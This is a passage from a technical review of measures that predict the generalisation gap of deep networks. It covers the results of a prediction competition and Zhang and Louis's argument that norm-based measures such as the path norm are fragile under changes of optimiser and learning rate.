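| Margins on altered images | 5.7 | 44.6 | 35.0 | 9.3 |

Margins did best on the leaderboard but not in the final evaluation. On the final task with photographs of clothing, margins on blended images scored 1.5, which corresponds to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. On the public tasks, Natekar and Sharma also tried margins on unchanged training images, which scored 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 40.0 on SVHN. The product of spectral norms divided by the output margin scored 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on SVHN.

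The low scores for margins on CIFAR-10 are compatible with the $R^2$ of 0.94 that Jiang and colleagues obtained on the same images in 2018. Their regression fitted the weights of 20 numbers to networks whose gaps were already known, whereas a competition entry had to use one formula for every task and could not exploit differences in training error. The earlier result shows that margins at several layers contain information about the gap, but using that information requires a collection of similar networks with known test errors.

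The winning entry also does not support any particular bound. It counts the network's mistakes on blends of two training images. Each blend is a new image whose label is nearly certain, so this is close to testing the network on held-out data. Like a held-out test, the count can predict the generalisation gap without explaining why the network generalises.

### Small changes in training

These studies all compare networks whose gaps differ. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis, in *Position*, instead ask whether a measure stays the same when test error does. They call a measure *fragile* if small changes in training that hardly affect test error greatly change the measure's value or reverse its trend.

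Their main example is the path norm, which had done relatively well in the large studies. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images, changing only the optimiser or the learning rate. The optimisers were stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which updates the weights using small batches and keeps part of the previous step, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight. The test error was similar in all three cases.

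| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm with few images | Trend as images are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | about $10^5$ | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about $10^{-1}$ | goes both up and down |
| Adam | 0.001 | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the problem. With gradient descent, the ratio was about a tenth of the path norm and fell in parallel with it. With Adam, its trend also depended on the learning rate. A bound proportional to such a ratio can therefore be very loose. If the ratio differs by a factor of 1,000 between two networks with the same test error, and the bound is valid for both, it must be at least 1,000 times too large for one of them.

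The trend during training also depended on the optimiser. With gradient descent, the network classified all the training images correctly after about 27 passes through the data, and the ratio of path norm to margin then gradually fell. With Adam at the same learning rate, this took about 114 passes, and the ratio kept rising afterwards. Zhang and Louis suggest that training continues to enlarge the scores after the network has fitted the data, and that Adam enlarges them more.

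A third test used networks trained on 10,000 two-class images, with wrong labels on a growing share of them, which raises the test error. As that share grew, the path norm trended in opposite directions at Adam learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001.

A simpler model, linear regression, suggests why the optimiser matters. The $p$-norm of a weight vector is the $p$-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power $p$. Suppose training picks the solution with the smallest $p$-norm, for $p$ between 1 and 2, and we then measure that solution's $r$-norm. Earlier work by Zhang and Louis found that, as the sample grows, the $r$-norm keeps changing in one direction if $r < 2(p-1)$ and levels off if $r > 2(p-1)$. For example, the 1.5-norm keeps changing if training minimises the 2-norm and levels off if training minimises the 1.5-norm. Zhang and Louis propose that Adam and gradient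 descent similarly favour different solutions in a deep network, so that the same norm follows different curves.

Some measures are stable because they are insensitive, even to changes that affect test error. A PAC-Bayes measure, which compares the length of the weight vector with the noise that the weights tolerate, changed little between optimisers. But it also had nearly the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although test errors clearly differed. A parameter count is even more stable, but it does not depend on the data.

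Zhang and Louis reply to several objections, including that a good measure should react to the optimiser because different optimisers lead to different classifiers. They agree, and object only to measures that swing widely when test error and predictions hardly change. This reply is strongest for their proof that two training schedules can produce identical classifiers with very different weights. It is weaker for the FashionMNIST experiment, because two networks with similar test errors may still make different mistakes, and the path norm might reflect real differences between them.

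Another objection is that better measures already exist, including sharpness relative to the size of the weights and the whole distribution of margins, as in the 2018 study. Zhang and Louis answer that they tested normalised measures and ones that include the margin, and still found reversals. But their main experiments concern path norms and PAC-Bayes measures, so they provide little evidence about margins at hidden layers.

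They recommend reporting how any proposed measure behaves when the optimiser and learning rate change, when the data become harder, and after the network has fitted its training set. They compare measures against the marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis, which ranked the three image sets correctly. They accept the objection that this bound is stable partly because it leaves out the optimiser and feature learning, and they call the bound a calibration tool. If it stopped following the test error in some setting where a measure computed from the trained weights still followed it, they would count that as evidence for the second measure.
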